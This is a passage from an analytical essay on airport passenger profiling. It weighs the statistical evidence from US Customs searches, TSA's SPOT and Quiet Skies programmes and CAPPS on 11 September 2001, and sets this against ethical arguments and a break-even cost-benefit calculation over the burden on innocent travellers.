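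The interval therefore runs from about 0.1 to 700. The same record would fit group A being about a ninth as risky as group B or hundreds of times as risky. Even if the groups were equally risky, there would be a 19 per cent chance that at least one of two attackers came from group A. The estimated ratio would also have been infinite if group B's attacker had stayed at home, and zero if group A's had.

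More attackers would narrow the interval, but only slowly. In each row of this table, half the attackers come from each group, so the estimated ratio is always nine.

| Attackers in the record | Estimated ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.1 to 700 |
| 10 | 9 | 2.1 to 39 |
| 100 | 9 | 6.0 to 13.6 |

With ten attackers, the analyst could be fairly sure that group A was riskier, but not by how much. Under Press's square-root rule, screeners would check group A about 1.4 times as often as group B at one end of that interval and about six times as often at the other.

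The calculation also assumes that attackers act independently, which they often don't. The nineteen hijackers of 11 September 2001 belonged to one plot, and their leaders chose them together. Counting them as nineteen separate pieces of evidence about any group would make the interval much too narrow.

Jim Harper, a privacy lawyer at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told a Senate committee that terrorist attacks are too rare to form patterns that a computer or an officer could look for. Police learn to recognise theft or fraud, he said, because they see so much of it (Harper 2025, *Counterterrorism Security Conundrums and the Demerits of Watch-Listing*).

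Officials have other evidence, such as informants' reports and intercepted messages. A credible report that a particular organisation is recruiting in a particular city may be an excellent reason to check passengers from there for a month. But evidence about a plot doesn't give officials a base rate for a nationality or a religion, and it usually supports a much narrower rule than one covering a whole group.

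### Choosing the group and the period

The analyst also has to choose which groups to compare. Hu objected to base-rate tracking because everyone belongs to many groups with different rates, and the problem gets worse when attackers are few. Suppose the analyst divides the 100 million trips by nationality, age and route into 100 categories of a million trips each. Two attackers can fall into at most two categories, so at least 98 will have an observed rate of zero. Yet a category with no attackers in a million trips could still have a true rate of up to three in a million, 150 times the average for all passengers. An official who trusted the observed rates would check only passengers in the one or two categories where attackers had been found.

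Broader categories give steadier estimates but hide differences within them. Analysts can't decide how broad to make the categories by counting alone, so they also need some theory of why people attack aircraft.

Fifteen of the nineteen September 11 hijackers were Saudi citizens. An analyst could also have counted them as Arabs, Muslims, young men or foreign visitors, and each choice would have given a different base rate and sent different innocent people for extra checks. Three months later a British citizen tried to blow up an aircraft with explosives in his shoes, and the man who tried to bomb a flight over Detroit in 2009 was Nigerian. A nationality profile drawn from the hijackings would have missed both. A religious profile would have covered both, along with well over a billion other people, and airlines don't ask passengers their religion.

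Threats also change. Harper points out that the 2001 hijackers' method stopped working that same morning, when passengers on the fourth plane realised what was happening and fought back. Airlines have since hardened cockpit doors. An analyst who wants more attackers in the record has to include older cases, which involved different organisations, weapons and defences.

### When the record depends on earlier searches

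Smuggling is far easier to study, because officers catch smugglers every day. But who gets caught depends partly on who gets searched. Suppose 2 per cent of the passengers on each of two routes carry drugs, and inspectors search 900 people from the first route and 100 from the second. They will find about 18 carriers on the first and 2 on the second. If they then divide the next 1,000 searches in proportion to those finds, they will search 900 and 100 again. This can continue for years, with inspectors finding nine-tenths of their smugglers on the first route even though it is no riskier than the second.

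The US Customs Service, which searched arriving passengers for drugs and other contraband, based its guidance on professional judgement, field experience and past seizures. GAO's *U.S. Customs Service* (2000), an audit of its airport searches, describes a handbook with 43 factors that might justify a search. In 1999 a Customs committee concluded that a standard list "has little value in a constantly changing travel environment", and Customs replaced the 43 factors with six broad categories, such as behaviour, inconsistent answers and an alert from a dog.

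Dividing finds by searches removes the simplest version of the error. In the example, the hit rate, or the share of searches that find something, is 2 per cent on both routes. Officers can calculate it only if they record failed searches as carefully as successful ones. Even then, a hit rate is a positive predictive value, not a base rate, because inspectors search the people they find suspicious. If they are better at spotting nervous smugglers in one group than in another, the hit rates will differ even when the base rates are the same.

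Random searches get around this, and Customs had a programme for them called COMPEX. Inspectors examined a random sample of the passengers they had not targeted to estimate how many violations they were missing. They added these to the violations they had caught to estimate the violation rate among all passengers. In the 1998 fiscal year, targeted examinations found violations at 3.3 times this overall rate at New York's Kennedy airport, 6.3 times at Miami, 13 times at Chicago and 15 times at Los Angeles.

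These figures are probably the best evidence that officers can pick out smugglers much better than chance, but they are rough. The figure for Los Angeles had been 4.35 only a year earlier. GAO also found fault with how inspectors carried out random checks. Government Executive's *Customs, INS told to improve random inspection programs* (2001) reports that GAO staff watched inspectors glance at a vehicle in a COMPEX check, apparently without the compulsory interview and computer search. Careless random checks miss violations and make targeting look better than it is. If random checks found only half the violations present, a true fivefold advantage for targeting would look about tenfold.

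COMPEX also counted violations of every law that Customs enforced, not only drug smuggling. It measured targeting as a whole, including the effects of dogs, tip-offs, odd behaviour and flights from particular countries, so its results do not show how much a passenger's nationality or race would have added.

### Customs searches at American airports

About 140 million international air passengers entered the United States in the 1997 and 1998 fiscal years. Customs inspectors carried out personal searches on about 102,000 of them, or one in 1,400. GAO analysed the records at a senator's request after passengers sued Customs, alleging that inspectors had chosen them because of their race.

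| Most intrusive search | Passengers | Found with contraband |
|---|---|---|
| Pat-down | 96,769 | 3% |
| Strip search | 3,872 | 23% |
| X-ray | 1,419 | 31% |

The hit rate was higher for searches that required stronger evidence. Customs policy required only "some" suspicion for a pat-down but reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, for anything more intrusive. Inspectors also usually learned something from the pat-down before going further.

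Race and sex were strongly related to what happened after the pat-down. In 1998, Black women who were US citizens were nine times as likely as white women who were citizens to be X-rayed. GAO calculated that, among those X-rayed, the Black women were less than half as likely to be carrying contraband. Inspectors seem to have sent Black women for X-rays on weaker evidence, which would make this inaccurate profiling as well as unequal treatment.

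The pattern was different for strip searches. Inspectors were more likely to strip-search white men than Black men, but the Black men they strip-searched were about two and a half times as likely to be carrying contraband. If a low hit rate proved prejudice, inspectors would have been prejudiced against Black women in one kind of search and against white men in another. That is possible, but these hit rates are averages, so the infra-marginality problem from the third section applies to them. GAO also had no data on each flight's origin, which inspectors said they took into account.

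Customs welcomed the audit, saying that GAO had found no pattern of discrimination. GAO replied that it had not examined the causes of the patterns and so had not assessed discrimination. Even so, the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Trade and Passenger Processing* (2002), which reviewed the same searches, again reported that GAO had not found inspectors choosing people unfairly.

GAO could not calculate the selection rate for any race, because Customs had no data on the race of the passengers it did not select. Members at a U.S. House hearing heard that 43.3 per cent of the 50,892 passengers searched in one year were Black or Hispanic, but nobody could say what share of the 71.5 million arriving passengers were. Customs promised to work with the immigration service to collect the missing data, and the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Protecting the Public* (2003) describes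 it as still working on this. Without these data, neither side could show whether Customs scrutinised racial groups roughly equally.

Customs changed its searches a great deal in the meantime. From May 1999, inspectors needed a supervisor's approval to pat someone down for contraband, though not for a weapon. Customs also retrained its staff, began publishing weekly search results by race and sex, and let passengers at some airports choose a body scanner instead of a pat-down.

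| | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 (first eight months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal searches of air passengers | 23,108 | 9,013 | 6,103 |
| Seizures of cocaine, heroin or ecstasy | 514 | 645 | 736 |
| Seizures per 100 searches | 2.2 | 7.2 | 12.1 |
| Black passengers' share of searches | 21% | 27% | 32% |
| White passengers' share of searches | 35% | 31% | 27% |

The years are fiscal years, and the last two rows leave out 2,666 searches in 1999 for which inspectors recorded no race. Between 1999 and 2000, inspectors cut searches by 61 per cent and made 25 per cent more drug seizures. The number of passengers they searched without finding any of the three drugs fell from about 22,600 to about 8,400.

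Critics of racial profiling cite this episode, and it supports them up to a point. Thousands of people had been through searches that added nothing to the number of seizures. But even before the reforms, Customs had told inspectors never to use race as a ground for suspicion, so the change wasn't simply from a racial profile to a neutral one. Several reforms also happened at once, the amount of smuggling may have changed, and the Inspector General did not verify Customs' figures.

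The reforms also do not appear to have made searches more equal between races. Inspectors searched far fewer Black passengers, but searches of white and Hispanic passengers fell even faster, so the Black share of searches rose. Missing race data from 1999 could account for some of the rise. The reforms were a great success if judged by how many innocent people officers search. But Binns's worry about an "over-examined" group concerns search rates relative to other groups, and by that measure things may have got worse.

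Hit rates also differed widely between airports. In the 2000 fiscal year, inspectors searched about 0.018 per cent of arriving passengers in Atlanta and 0.015 per cent in Los Angeles. They found violations in 51 per cent of the searches in Atlanta and under 4 per cent of those in Los Angeles. The Inspector General did not look for the reasons. The gap could come from differences in the passengers or the inspectors, and a national figure for the accuracy of profiling would not show it.

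### TSA's behaviour detection officers

TSA's behaviour detection programme, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), tried to find dangerous passengers without using group traits. Two officers watched the queue, gave passengers points for signs of stress, fear or deception, and referred anyone above a threshold for questioning and a search. If the points kept rising, or the officers found something such as a forged document, they called the police. TSA spent about $900 million on the programme between 2007 and GAO's review in 2013.

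GAO first examined whether people can detect deception by watching. It reviewed four meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, covering more than 400 experiments. Observers told lies from truth correctly about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. One meta-analysis found that police and other trained people did no better than anyone else. If airport officers were right 54 per cent of the time about attackers and innocent people alike, their suspicion would multiply the odds that a passenger was an attacker by 54/46, or about 1.17. A risk of one in 50 million would become about one in 43 million.

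Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that different officers could interpret certain behaviours differently. Referral rates also varied. Over two years, some officers made no referrals while others made up to 26 for every 160 hours of work. The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than anything else GAO examined.

Over the 2011 and 2012 fiscal years, officers at 49 airports referred about 61,000 passengers for extra checks. They passed 8,700 of these on to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6 per cent of the 61,000. Reasons for the arrests included forged documents, drugs, undeclared currency and outstanding warrants. TSA said that 50 to 60 cases had gone to other agencies to be checked for links with terrorism, but that it rarely if ever learned the outcome.

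The best evidence in SPOT's favour was a study that the Homeland Security Department published in 2011. It compared 23,265 passengers whom officers at 43 airports had chosen by their behaviour with 71,589 chosen at random. Depending on the outcome measured, SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to pick out a "high-risk" passenger, such as one with a fraudulent document or one whom the police later arrested.

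GAO found so many faults in the study that it considered the results inconclusive. The officers who searched the passengers knew which of them had been chosen at random, and may have searched them less carefully. Officers at one airport picked "random" passengers by calling out a number that came into their heads. Staff at some airports left out types of passenger they thought it unreasonable to search. The arrest figures had a more basic flaw, because passengers selected by SPOT started with many of the points needed for a police referral, while random passengers started with few or none. The selected passengers were therefore more likely to meet the police, and so to be arrested.

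All of these faults probably made SPOT look more effective than it was, but they don't show that it was useless, and GAO didn't claim they did. GAO concluded that the share of high-risk passengers in the ordinary population "remains unknown", so nobody could say how much better than chance the officers were. It advised limiting the programme's funding until TSA had scientific evidence that the programme worked. The department disagreed and called GAO's analysis misleading.

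A 2010 study of a similar programme in another country, which GAO also describes, bears more directly on profiling. Officers there chose some passengers for their behaviour, and security officials followed up on these more often than on passengers chosen at random. The two groups also differed in appearance. When the researchers used a control group that matched the selected passengers in physical attributes, the difference in follow-up disappeared. They attributed the first result more to profiling than to reading behaviour. The sample was small, and the outcome was whether officials asked further questions, not whether anyone was guilty. Still, the study suggests that the behaviour officers record on a form may partly reflect a passenger's appearance.

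Even a perfect study of SPOT would have measured mostly how well it caught forgers, drug carriers and people the police already wanted. In a 2008 review for the Defense Department, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, objected that studies of this kind wrongly treat success in finding drug smugglers as success in finding terrorists. Officers can search a passenger to find out whether he is smuggling drugs. Terrorists might be as nervous as smugglers or not nervous at all, and there are too few cases to check.

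### CAPPS on 11 September 2001

CAPPS, the American system that scored passengers from their booking data, is the only profile in this history that was applied to a large group of real attackers. According to the notes to the 9/11 Commission's report, it selected ten of the nineteen hijackers, including nine of the ten on the two American Airlines flights. One of the ten it selected, Mohamed Atta, was apparently chosen at random.

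The count slightly overstates how many hijackers the computer selected. The 9/11 Commission's *911 Report* lists three of the five hijackers on Flight 77 as CAPPS selections. A check-in agent selected the other two, who were brothers, because one had no photo identification and couldn't understand English, and both seemed suspicious. The total can include nine of the ten hijackers on the American flights only if it counts at least one of these brothers. Early reports gave lower figures. CBS News' *Hijackers Aroused Suspicion* put the total at nine, with six selected by computer.

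Leaving out Atta and the brothers, the scoring picked out about seven of the remaining sixteen hijackers. If CAPPS usually flagged one passenger in ten, it would have picked one or two of them by chance. So the scoring very likely did better than chance, without any information on race, religion or national origin, although it took some account of foreign passports. But the hijackers were part of one plot, and whatever made one of their bookings look unusual probably applied to several others, so the result is closer to one success than to seven independent ones.

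The selections made no difference to the September 11 attacks because selection affected only checked luggage at the time. On Flight 77, the airline held the selected men's bags until the men had boarded. According to the 9/11 Commission's notes, even if the hijackers had failed to answer the standard security questions, the airline would only have screened their bags for explosives. The hijackers on at least one of the flights had knives.

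Defenders of profiling can plausibly argue that a better check on the people it selected might have stopped some of the hijackers. Defenders of equal scrutiny can reply that a better checkpoint for everyone would have worked on all nineteen. Both sides are assuming the results of searches that nobody carried out.

### Five false matches out of six

According to EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022), an article by a network of digital rights groups, the European Commission found that five out of six people flagged by automated checks of passenger name records were false matches. EDRi thinks this should have been enough for the EU's Court of Justice to find the system unsuitable. The court instead relied on the requirement that a person check each match.

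When five of every six matches are wrong, the positive predictive value is one in six, but the false positive rate can still be very low. If the system flags 600 of a million passengers and 500 of those matches are false, it wrongly flags only 0.05 per cent of innocent passengers. A hit rate of one in six is also about four times that of Customs searches in the late 1990s, and far higher than any profile could achieve if it looked only for attackers on aircraft.

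The figure also can't show how accurate the general criteria used in profiles are, because it includes database matches. Mistaking a traveller for a wanted person with the same name is a different kind of error from flagging an innocent tourist who fits a profile.

The harm a false match does depends on what follows it. If an official spots the mistake in the record and deletes it, the traveller has lost some privacy and may never know. EDRi worries that officials will tend to trust the computer, so that more false matches would lead to questioning or a search.

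### The end of Quiet Skies

Quiet Skies let undercover air marshals on flights watch passengers whom TSA's rules had selected. When Kristi Noem closed the programme in June 2025, her department cited its cost and its failure to stop any attack.

No published evaluation supports or refutes this with data. Harper told the Senate that the programme had improved security marginally or not at all. He also noted that the number of rules and the examples were blacked out in the public version of a 2020 report on the programme by the department's Inspector General. Outsiders therefore don't know what the rules selected for, how many people they picked or how many of those turned out to be of any interest.

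Quiet Skies stopped no attack, but this is only slight evidence against it. In the airport example, equal scrutiny would have a 74 per cent chance of catching nobody in 15 years. The even split, a profile that catches nearly three times as many attackers on average, would still have a 43 per cent chance of catching nobody. A record of zero would count about as much against most programmes aimed at something so rare.

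The dispute was more about motives than results. The Washington Examiner (2025) reported that Noem called the programme a "political rolodex" of the Biden administration. Her department said its investigation had found documents, correspondence and timelines showing inconsistent treatment. In a letter to Noem, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2025) cited secret lists that exempted foreign dignitaries, athletes and some journalists. He also said that Senator Jeanne Shaheen's husband had received an exemption after a political intervention, despite having travelled with suspected terrorists.

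The best-known person on the other side of the complaint was Tulsi Gabbard, a former Democratic congresswoman who became Donald Trump's director of national intelligence. In a release from Sen. Paul's office, she said the programme had targeted ordinary Americans and political opponents for nearly two decades. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, answered in a statement published by the committee's Democrats that her selection had been automatic and that the process had worked the same way under both parties, including in Trump's first term. He also said the department was scapegoating TSA staff who had only done their jobs.

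Both accounts could be partly true. A computer can apply the same rule to everyone while an official quietly removes a well-connected person from the results. Proof of exemptions would show favouritism towards the people who got them, but not that anyone had added Gabbard for political reasons. The public evidence is much stronger for favouritism than for political targeting, and most of it came from a department whose leaders wanted to close the programme.

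The exemptions matter more to the argument about profiling than the politics do. An attacker's chance of evading a rule depends on who can be exempted from it, and the list of exempted people was also secret. Even an accurate profile becomes less accurate if officials can exempt people for reasons unrelated to risk.

### Whether deterrence answers the lack of results

Defenders can reply that such a programme may be working perfectly even if it never catches anyone, because a good security measure deters attackers, and attacks that nobody attempts leave no record.

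This reply is logically correct, and it is a good reason not to judge a programme by arrests alone. But it could be used to defend any programme, even one that does nothing, so it can't be a reason to choose profiles over random checks, or random checks over profiles. To choose between them on grounds of deterrence, officials would need to know how members of each group respond to a change in the rate of checks, and as Harcourt found, nobody has measured that.

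Deterrence also depends on what attackers believe. People can't fear a rule they have never heard of, although they may know that secret rules exist. The 2001 hijackers had no reason to fear CAPPS selection, because it only delayed their luggage.

Deterrence does leave some evidence. Captured plotters sometimes explain why they changed their plans. For smuggling, regular random checks would detect it. If officers doubled their searches on one route and the share of smugglers in the random sample fell, the extra searches would have discouraged some of them. Customs could have run this kind of test with COMPEX if its inspectors had done the random checks properly.

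For attacks on aircraft, the same approach would take far too long. Suppose people attempt an attack once every ten years while a profile is running, and ending the profile doubles the rate to once every five years. The chance of two or more attempts in the ten years after it ended would be 59 per cent, but it would be 26 per cent even if ending the profile had made no difference. Quiet Skies ended only in 2025, so even a large effect on security would probably go undetected for decades.

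## Weighing harm prevented against the burden on innocent travellers

If officials can't learn for decades whether a profile prevents attacks, they have to decide whether to use it by weighing its likely benefit against the burden on the innocent people it selects. The best-known philosophical attempt to do this is *Racial Profiling* (2004), by the philosopher Mathias Risse and the economist Richard Zeckhauser. They wrote mainly about American police and black drivers, but airports were one of their three main examples. They concluded that profiling by race can be justifiable even in a racist society, under conditions that vary from place to place and group to group.

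### Risse and Zeckhauser's assumptions

Risse and Zeckhauser's argument rests on two factual assumptions. The first is that membership of certain racial groups correlates significantly with a tendency to commit certain crimes. The second is that police who stop, search or investigate those groups at different rates can prevent more crime than they could by any other method that cost as much and caused as much disruption. Risse and Zeckhauser accept that if either assumption is false, there is nothing left to debate, because police would be imposing a burden with no benefit.

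The second assumption can fail even where the first holds. Race may predict a crime only because it correlates with something officers can observe directly, and once they have observed it, race adds nothing to the prediction. Nobody has shown that either assumption is true for attacks on aircraft. At most, then, the argument implies that ethnic profiling at airports might be justifiable if an accurate and effective profile existed.

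Risse and Zeckhauser define racial profiling as any police action that relies on a person's race, ethnicity or national origin and not only on behaviour. They worded it to include cases where police consider both race and behaviour, such as stopping 40 per cent of black drivers and 20 per cent of white drivers for the same slight speeding. An airport rule that combined nationality with paying cash would also count. Their definition is broader than Mogensen's because it also covers a search for a suspect whose race a witness has described.

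Much of the public anger about profiling concerns abuse, which Risse and Zeckhauser treat as a wrong separate from profiling itself. In 1992, Maryland police stopped Robert Wilkins, a lawyer on his way home from a funeral, for driving 60 miles an hour in a 55 zone. They made his group stand in the rain while dogs searched the car, and they found nothing. Risse and Zeckhauser propose training, video recording and harsh punishment to deal with such cases. They argue that abuse would continue if profiling ended, and that profiling would still need a justification if abuse ended.

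Both points are true, but the two problems are still connected for someone adding up harms. Risse and Zeckhauser allow that profiling may sometimes cause abuse, and they take no view on how often. If it does, that abuse belongs in the calculation, along with everything else that would not have happened without profiling.

Risse and Zeckhauser also set aside disproportionate screening, which they define as checking a group more than the investigation needs. Suppose a witness's evidence makes it 60 per cent likely that a black man committed a crime, and black men are 25 per cent of the population. A black man is then 2.4 times as likely to be guilty as someone chosen at random. But police who searched only the most likely group would let everyone else commit a "free crime", so Risse and Zeckhauser would search every group, at different rates.

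Relying too heavily on a profile can also let the culprit go. In 2002, the authorities looking for a sniper around Washington, D.C. expected a white man working alone. The two black men responsible are believed to have driven through roadblocks with incriminating evidence in their car.

### Why airports seem easier to justify than highways

According to Risse and Zeckhauser, profiling is more controversial when the threat is less immediate, when people have less reason to expect a check, and when the check burdens them more. Highway drug searches are controversial on all three counts. The officer isn't responding to a particular crime, and a driver can't plan for the stop or know when the next one will come.

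Profiling is easier to justify at airports than on highways. Hijacking is a definite threat, everyone who flies expects a check, and passengers can leave home early to allow time for it. Passengers a profile selects can also see officers searching many others it did not select. Risse and Zeckhauser therefore focus mostly on highways, reasoning that an argument strong enough to justify profiling there would also justify it at airports.

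Randall Kennedy, a law professor at Harvard, proposed searching everyone at airports instead of using a profile. Risse and Zeckhauser agree that this is possible at airports, though not on highways, but they think it is a poor use of money. They argue that if equal treatment costs more for the same security, black Americans would gain more from society spending even part of the extra money on reducing racism. They may be right about the money, but an airport cannot transfer its savings on screening to schools or housing, and nothing obliges a government to do so.

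### Where the hurt comes from

Kennedy also argued that defenders of profiling leave out a large harm, the resentment, hurt and loss of trust in police that it causes among minorities. Risse and Zeckhauser accept that these harms count but think that profiling itself causes little of them. They call the harm "expressive", meaning that it occurs mainly because of harm attached to other practices. If a department store takes 45 minutes to process a credit application, a white customer may blame incompetence. A black customer who has often met discrimination may reasonably suspect it again, so the wait hurts more.

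They support this claim with two thought experiments. They conjecture that nobody would resent the use of race in investigations in a society exactly like the United States but without racism. And if the Supreme Court banned racial profiling tomorrow, resentment would hardly fall, because the racism would remain. A cost-benefit calculation should therefore count only the harm that profiling adds, which they think is modest. They admit that they can't prove this and that their argument "leaves an empirical gap".

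It is correct to count only the harm that profiling adds, but the first thought experiment does not measure that harm. If a light push breaks the arm of someone with brittle bones, the push caused the fracture, even though it would not have hurt a healthy person. In the same way, even if profiling hurts people only because they live in a racist society, it still causes all the additional hurt. The second thought experiment is the right test, but Risse and Zeckhauser only guess at its result.

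The political philosopher Annabelle Lever disputed that guess in a 2005 reply, *Why Racial Profiling is Hard to Justify*. She argued that profiling adds to racism as well as reflecting it, because it officially links black people with crime. She also claimed, in extracts included in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Racial Profiling* (2014), that innocent people may fear violence or death at the hands of police even when the officer is polite. That fear is a serious burden, but it probably applies less to airports, because Lever makes the point especially about places where bystanders can't easily watch or intervene, and most passengers are searched in front of a queue. The queue may, however, make the search more embarrassing.

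Lever also argued that if a search is a minor matter that innocent black people should put up with, innocent white people can put up with it too, and police could search at random instead of profiling. This reply fails if random searches catch far fewer criminals, as Risse and Zeckhauser assume, but it does answer anyone who defends an airport profile only by saying that a bag search is trivial.

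In a second exchange, Lever (2007) admitted that she had misread one part of Risse and Zeckhauser's argument. She had thought they needed to show that profiling was not itself racist, whereas they held that its harms could be mostly expressive even if it was. But she stood by her 2005 objections, including that existing racism makes even minor harms harder to bear and to justify. She now supported this objection with an example from philosopher Sally Haslanger. A hospital short of sterile gloves should give priority to patients with weak immune systems, because an infection would do them more harm. Similarly, a burden that falls on people who already suffer unjustly needs a stronger justification than the same burden on others. Lever thinks profiling might meet that standard in exceptional circumstances, but not as a normal part of police work. She reports that Risse had by then conceded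 that the 2004 article might have underestimated the incremental harm.

Benjamin Eidelson, a legal philosopher, also rejects the idea that people mistakenly blame profiling for hurt that racism causes, and Mogensen sides with him and Lever. In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), Eidelson argues that racial profiling is not wrong in itself but can be wrong because of its effects, so his case depends heavily on the hurt being one of them. He accepts the awkward implication that there might be no substantial moral objection to a secret profile in a hypothetical case where it harmed nobody, but he does not think anyone has a persuasive argument for secret profiling in the real world. At airports, one problem is that the selection rules are usually secret but the searches are not, so a man whom officers pull aside on every trip, along with others who look like him, will suspect that he is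 being profiled.

Airport screening is also a hard case for Risse and Zeckhauser's claim that profiling adds little to the harm of existing prejudice. One reader told them that prejudice against Arab Americans had been fairly mild before September 2001, and that profiling may have turned it into open stigma. If so, most of the harm was new. Risse and Zeckhauser replied that the shock of the attacks makes this case hard to compare with others, but that doesn't rebut the objection.

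Researchers have tried to measure the hurt caused by screening at Ben-Gurion Airport in Israel, which has long profiled passengers. For *Ethnic profiling in airport screening*, Hasisi, Margalioth and Orgad interviewed 918 randomly chosen passengers after check-in, including 308 Israeli Jews and 306 Arab citizens of Israel. According to The Journalist's Resource, which summarises research for reporters, negative feelings towards airport security did not arise from ethnicity. This suggests that what officers do to a passenger matters more than which group the passenger belongs to. Profiling may still be harmful, since a profile determines who goes through the unpleasant procedures. The survey also missed anyone who had stopped flying because of them.

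### Schauer's half hour

Frederick Schauer, whose defence of generalisation Binns discusses, is much more hesitant about using ethnicity in airport screening than about many other uses of group statistics. His 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* defends many such uses, including those of insurers and tax inspectors.

In *Profiling, Good and Bad* (Harvard Magazine, 2004), Schauer says that in the months after September 2001 flight attendants worried about youngish Middle Eastern men. Statistically, they had much more reason to fear a paroled explosives expert who belonged to a militia and had paid cash for a one-way ticket. Nobody can see those facts by looking down the aisle, but people can often see ethnicity, and Schauer thinks this leads them to use it too much. Even if an accurate profile gave ethnicity little weight, officers might therefore still treat it as the main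 factor.

Schauer also denies that leaving ethnicity out of screening usually leads to deaths. Most often, he says, it comes at "the price of arriving 30 minutes earlier at the airport". With more time, officers could examine all the other factors more closely and make up for the missing one.

Daniel Pipes, a historian who favours profiling, reviewed Schauer's book in *A Call for Intelligent Profiling* (Middle East Forum). He reports that Schauer sees a "strong argument" for including Middle Eastern background as one factor among dozens, but remains ambivalent because the extra half hour might make it unnecessary. Pipes treats this as a qualified endorsement and urges governments to use every factor with statistical value. Schauer's words support Pipes less than he suggests, because Schauer leaves open whether a factor with statistical value is worth using.

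Half an hour is a small burden for one passenger, but in the airport example, in which group A makes 10 million trips a year and group B makes 90 million, half an hour per trip would add up to 50 million hours a year. If an hour of a traveller's time is worth $20, that is $1 billion a year. Half an hour is about twice as long as the respondents in Nguyen and colleagues' survey would wait to avoid selection by demographic traits.

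The real burden of equal scrutiny could be far smaller, however. The even split gives each group 500,000 of the million checks and catches about 0.056 attackers a year, while equal scrutiny catches 0.02. Officers would need about 2.8 million checks to catch as many as the even split while checking both groups at the same rate. If each of the 1.8 million extra checks took ten minutes, they would take an average of about 11 seconds per passenger, and the officers' wages would add to the cost. But the burden would be very uneven, because officers would check group A about 220,000 fewer times than under the even split and group B about 2 million more times. Risse and Zeckhauser object that searching people whose race is good evidence of innocence raises its own fairness problem.

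### A break-even sum

Schauer's solution requires more staff. If the number of checks is fixed, someone has to decide whether the extra detections from a profile are worth the extra hurt, without knowing how large either is. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, use a method designed for this kind of ignorance. They estimate the net benefit of a security measure as

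net benefit = probability of attack × loss × reduction in risk − cost of the measure

Nobody knows the probability of an attack that would succeed without the measure, so Stewart and Mueller calculate how high it would have to be for the measure's benefits to equal its costs. Officials can then judge whether the real probability is likely to be higher. Stewart and Mueller found that a light barrier to protect the cockpit while its door is open would be worth its cost if one hijacking would otherwise succeed every 200 years. Air marshals, who cost $1.2 billion a year, would be worth it only if more than two hijackings a year would otherwise succeed.

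The same method can show how much hurt would cancel out a profile's benefit. Moving from equal scrutiny to the even split shifts 400,000 checks from group B to group A without adding any. The airport employs the same officers, and a million passengers, nearly all of them innocent, lose the same amount of time. If a check were equally unpleasant whoever received it, the profile would add no burden, and even a tiny gain in detections would justify it. Any extra burden must therefore come from checks hurting more when officers choose people by group.

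The profile catches about 0.036 more attackers a year. Suppose that each detection saves 200 lives, and that saving a life is worth $10 million, which is the kind of figure that American regulators use. Each detection is then worth $2 billion, and the gain is worth $71 million a year. Dividing by the 500,000 checks on group A gives

0.0356 × 200 × $10 million ÷ 500,000 ≈ $142

The profile does more good than harm if being selected by group costs each of these passengers less than $142 on top of the ordinary nuisance. Many people would accept less than that as compensation for one embarrassing search, so the result seems at first to support the profile.

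The break-even figure depends heavily on the inputs, though. This table keeps the total at two attackers a year and shows how the figure changes with the risk ratio and with how often a check finds the weapon.

| Risk of group A compared with group B | Checks always work | Checks work half the time | Checks work one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-ninth | −$31 | −$16 | −$3 |
| Equal | $0 | $0 | $0 |
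| Twice | $29 | $15 | $3 |
| 9 times | $142 | $71 | $14 |
| 39 times | $253 | $127 | $25 |

A negative figure means that the profile catches fewer attackers than equal scrutiny, so it would do harm even if nobody minded it. Two recorded attackers are too few to rule out any row of the table. Press told Discover magazine that a ratio of 100 was extremely unlikely for any real group and that 10 was more realistic. Raising the ratio from 10 to 100 increases the break-even figure only from $152 to $291. It can never exceed $320, because the even split checks only one in twenty members of group A, however dangerous the group is.

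The detection rate should include only weapons that ordinary screening would have missed. At the 24 per cent miss rate Persico and Todd cite for ordinary screening, the $142 falls to $34, even if secondary checks catch every weapon. Bruce Schneier doubts that the benefit is even that large. In *The Trouble with Airport Profiling* (2012), he asks whether anyone can describe a plot that would get past normal security but be caught by secondary screening.

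The number of attackers matters even more. Two a year in 100 million trips is convenient for an example but very high for a real airport system. With one attacker every ten years, the $142 falls to $7, and if ordinary screening would also catch three-quarters of them, it falls to under $2. An official could instead follow Stewart and Mueller and start with a guess about how much extra harm selection by group does. If it does $20 of extra harm per check, and all the other assumptions hold, the profile is worthwhile only if ordinary screening lets through at least one attacker every three and a half years.

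Other changes raise the break-even figure. Stewart and Mueller cite estimates that the 2001 attacks cost up to $200 billion, including lost business and tourism. That is $50 billion for each of the four aircraft, or 25 times the loss in the example, which would raise the figure to about $3,600. Hardened cockpit doors and passengers who fight back have made an attack on that scale less likely, but an official who feared one could justify almost any profile that worked.

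The profile may also hurt travellers whom officers don't check. If it makes every traveller in group A feel like a suspect, the $71 million is spread over 10 million trips, and the break-even figure is $7 a trip. If travellers in both groups dislike the policy, the figure is 71 cents. Respondents in Nguyen and colleagues' survey said they would wait ten minutes longer to avoid demographic selection than to avoid random selection, and few people value ten minutes at less than 71 cents. Taken literally, those answers imply a burden greater than the profile's whole benefit in the example, but answers about imaginary flights are weak evidence of what travellers would really give up.

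### Whether a sum can settle the matter

The calculation adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. Risse and Zeckhauser think the distribution matters. They say that where society does not widely accept unequal burdens, an overall gain to a group is one sufficient reason for imposing them on that group despite its objections. They argue that black Americans could meet this condition in the case of crime, because most crimes by black offenders have black victims. But they concede that black communities have good reason to be suspicious of this argument.

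They do not extend this reasoning to airports. They find it hard to see how special scrutiny there would benefit Arabs disproportionately, so Arab travellers keep a legitimate complaint. They mention that Arabs might benefit indirectly if screening prevented a hijacking by an Arab, since such an attack would bring great pain to the Arab community. Special scrutiny seemed easier to justify at airports than on highways because passengers expect to be checked, but it is harder to justify by the interests of the people who bear the burden.

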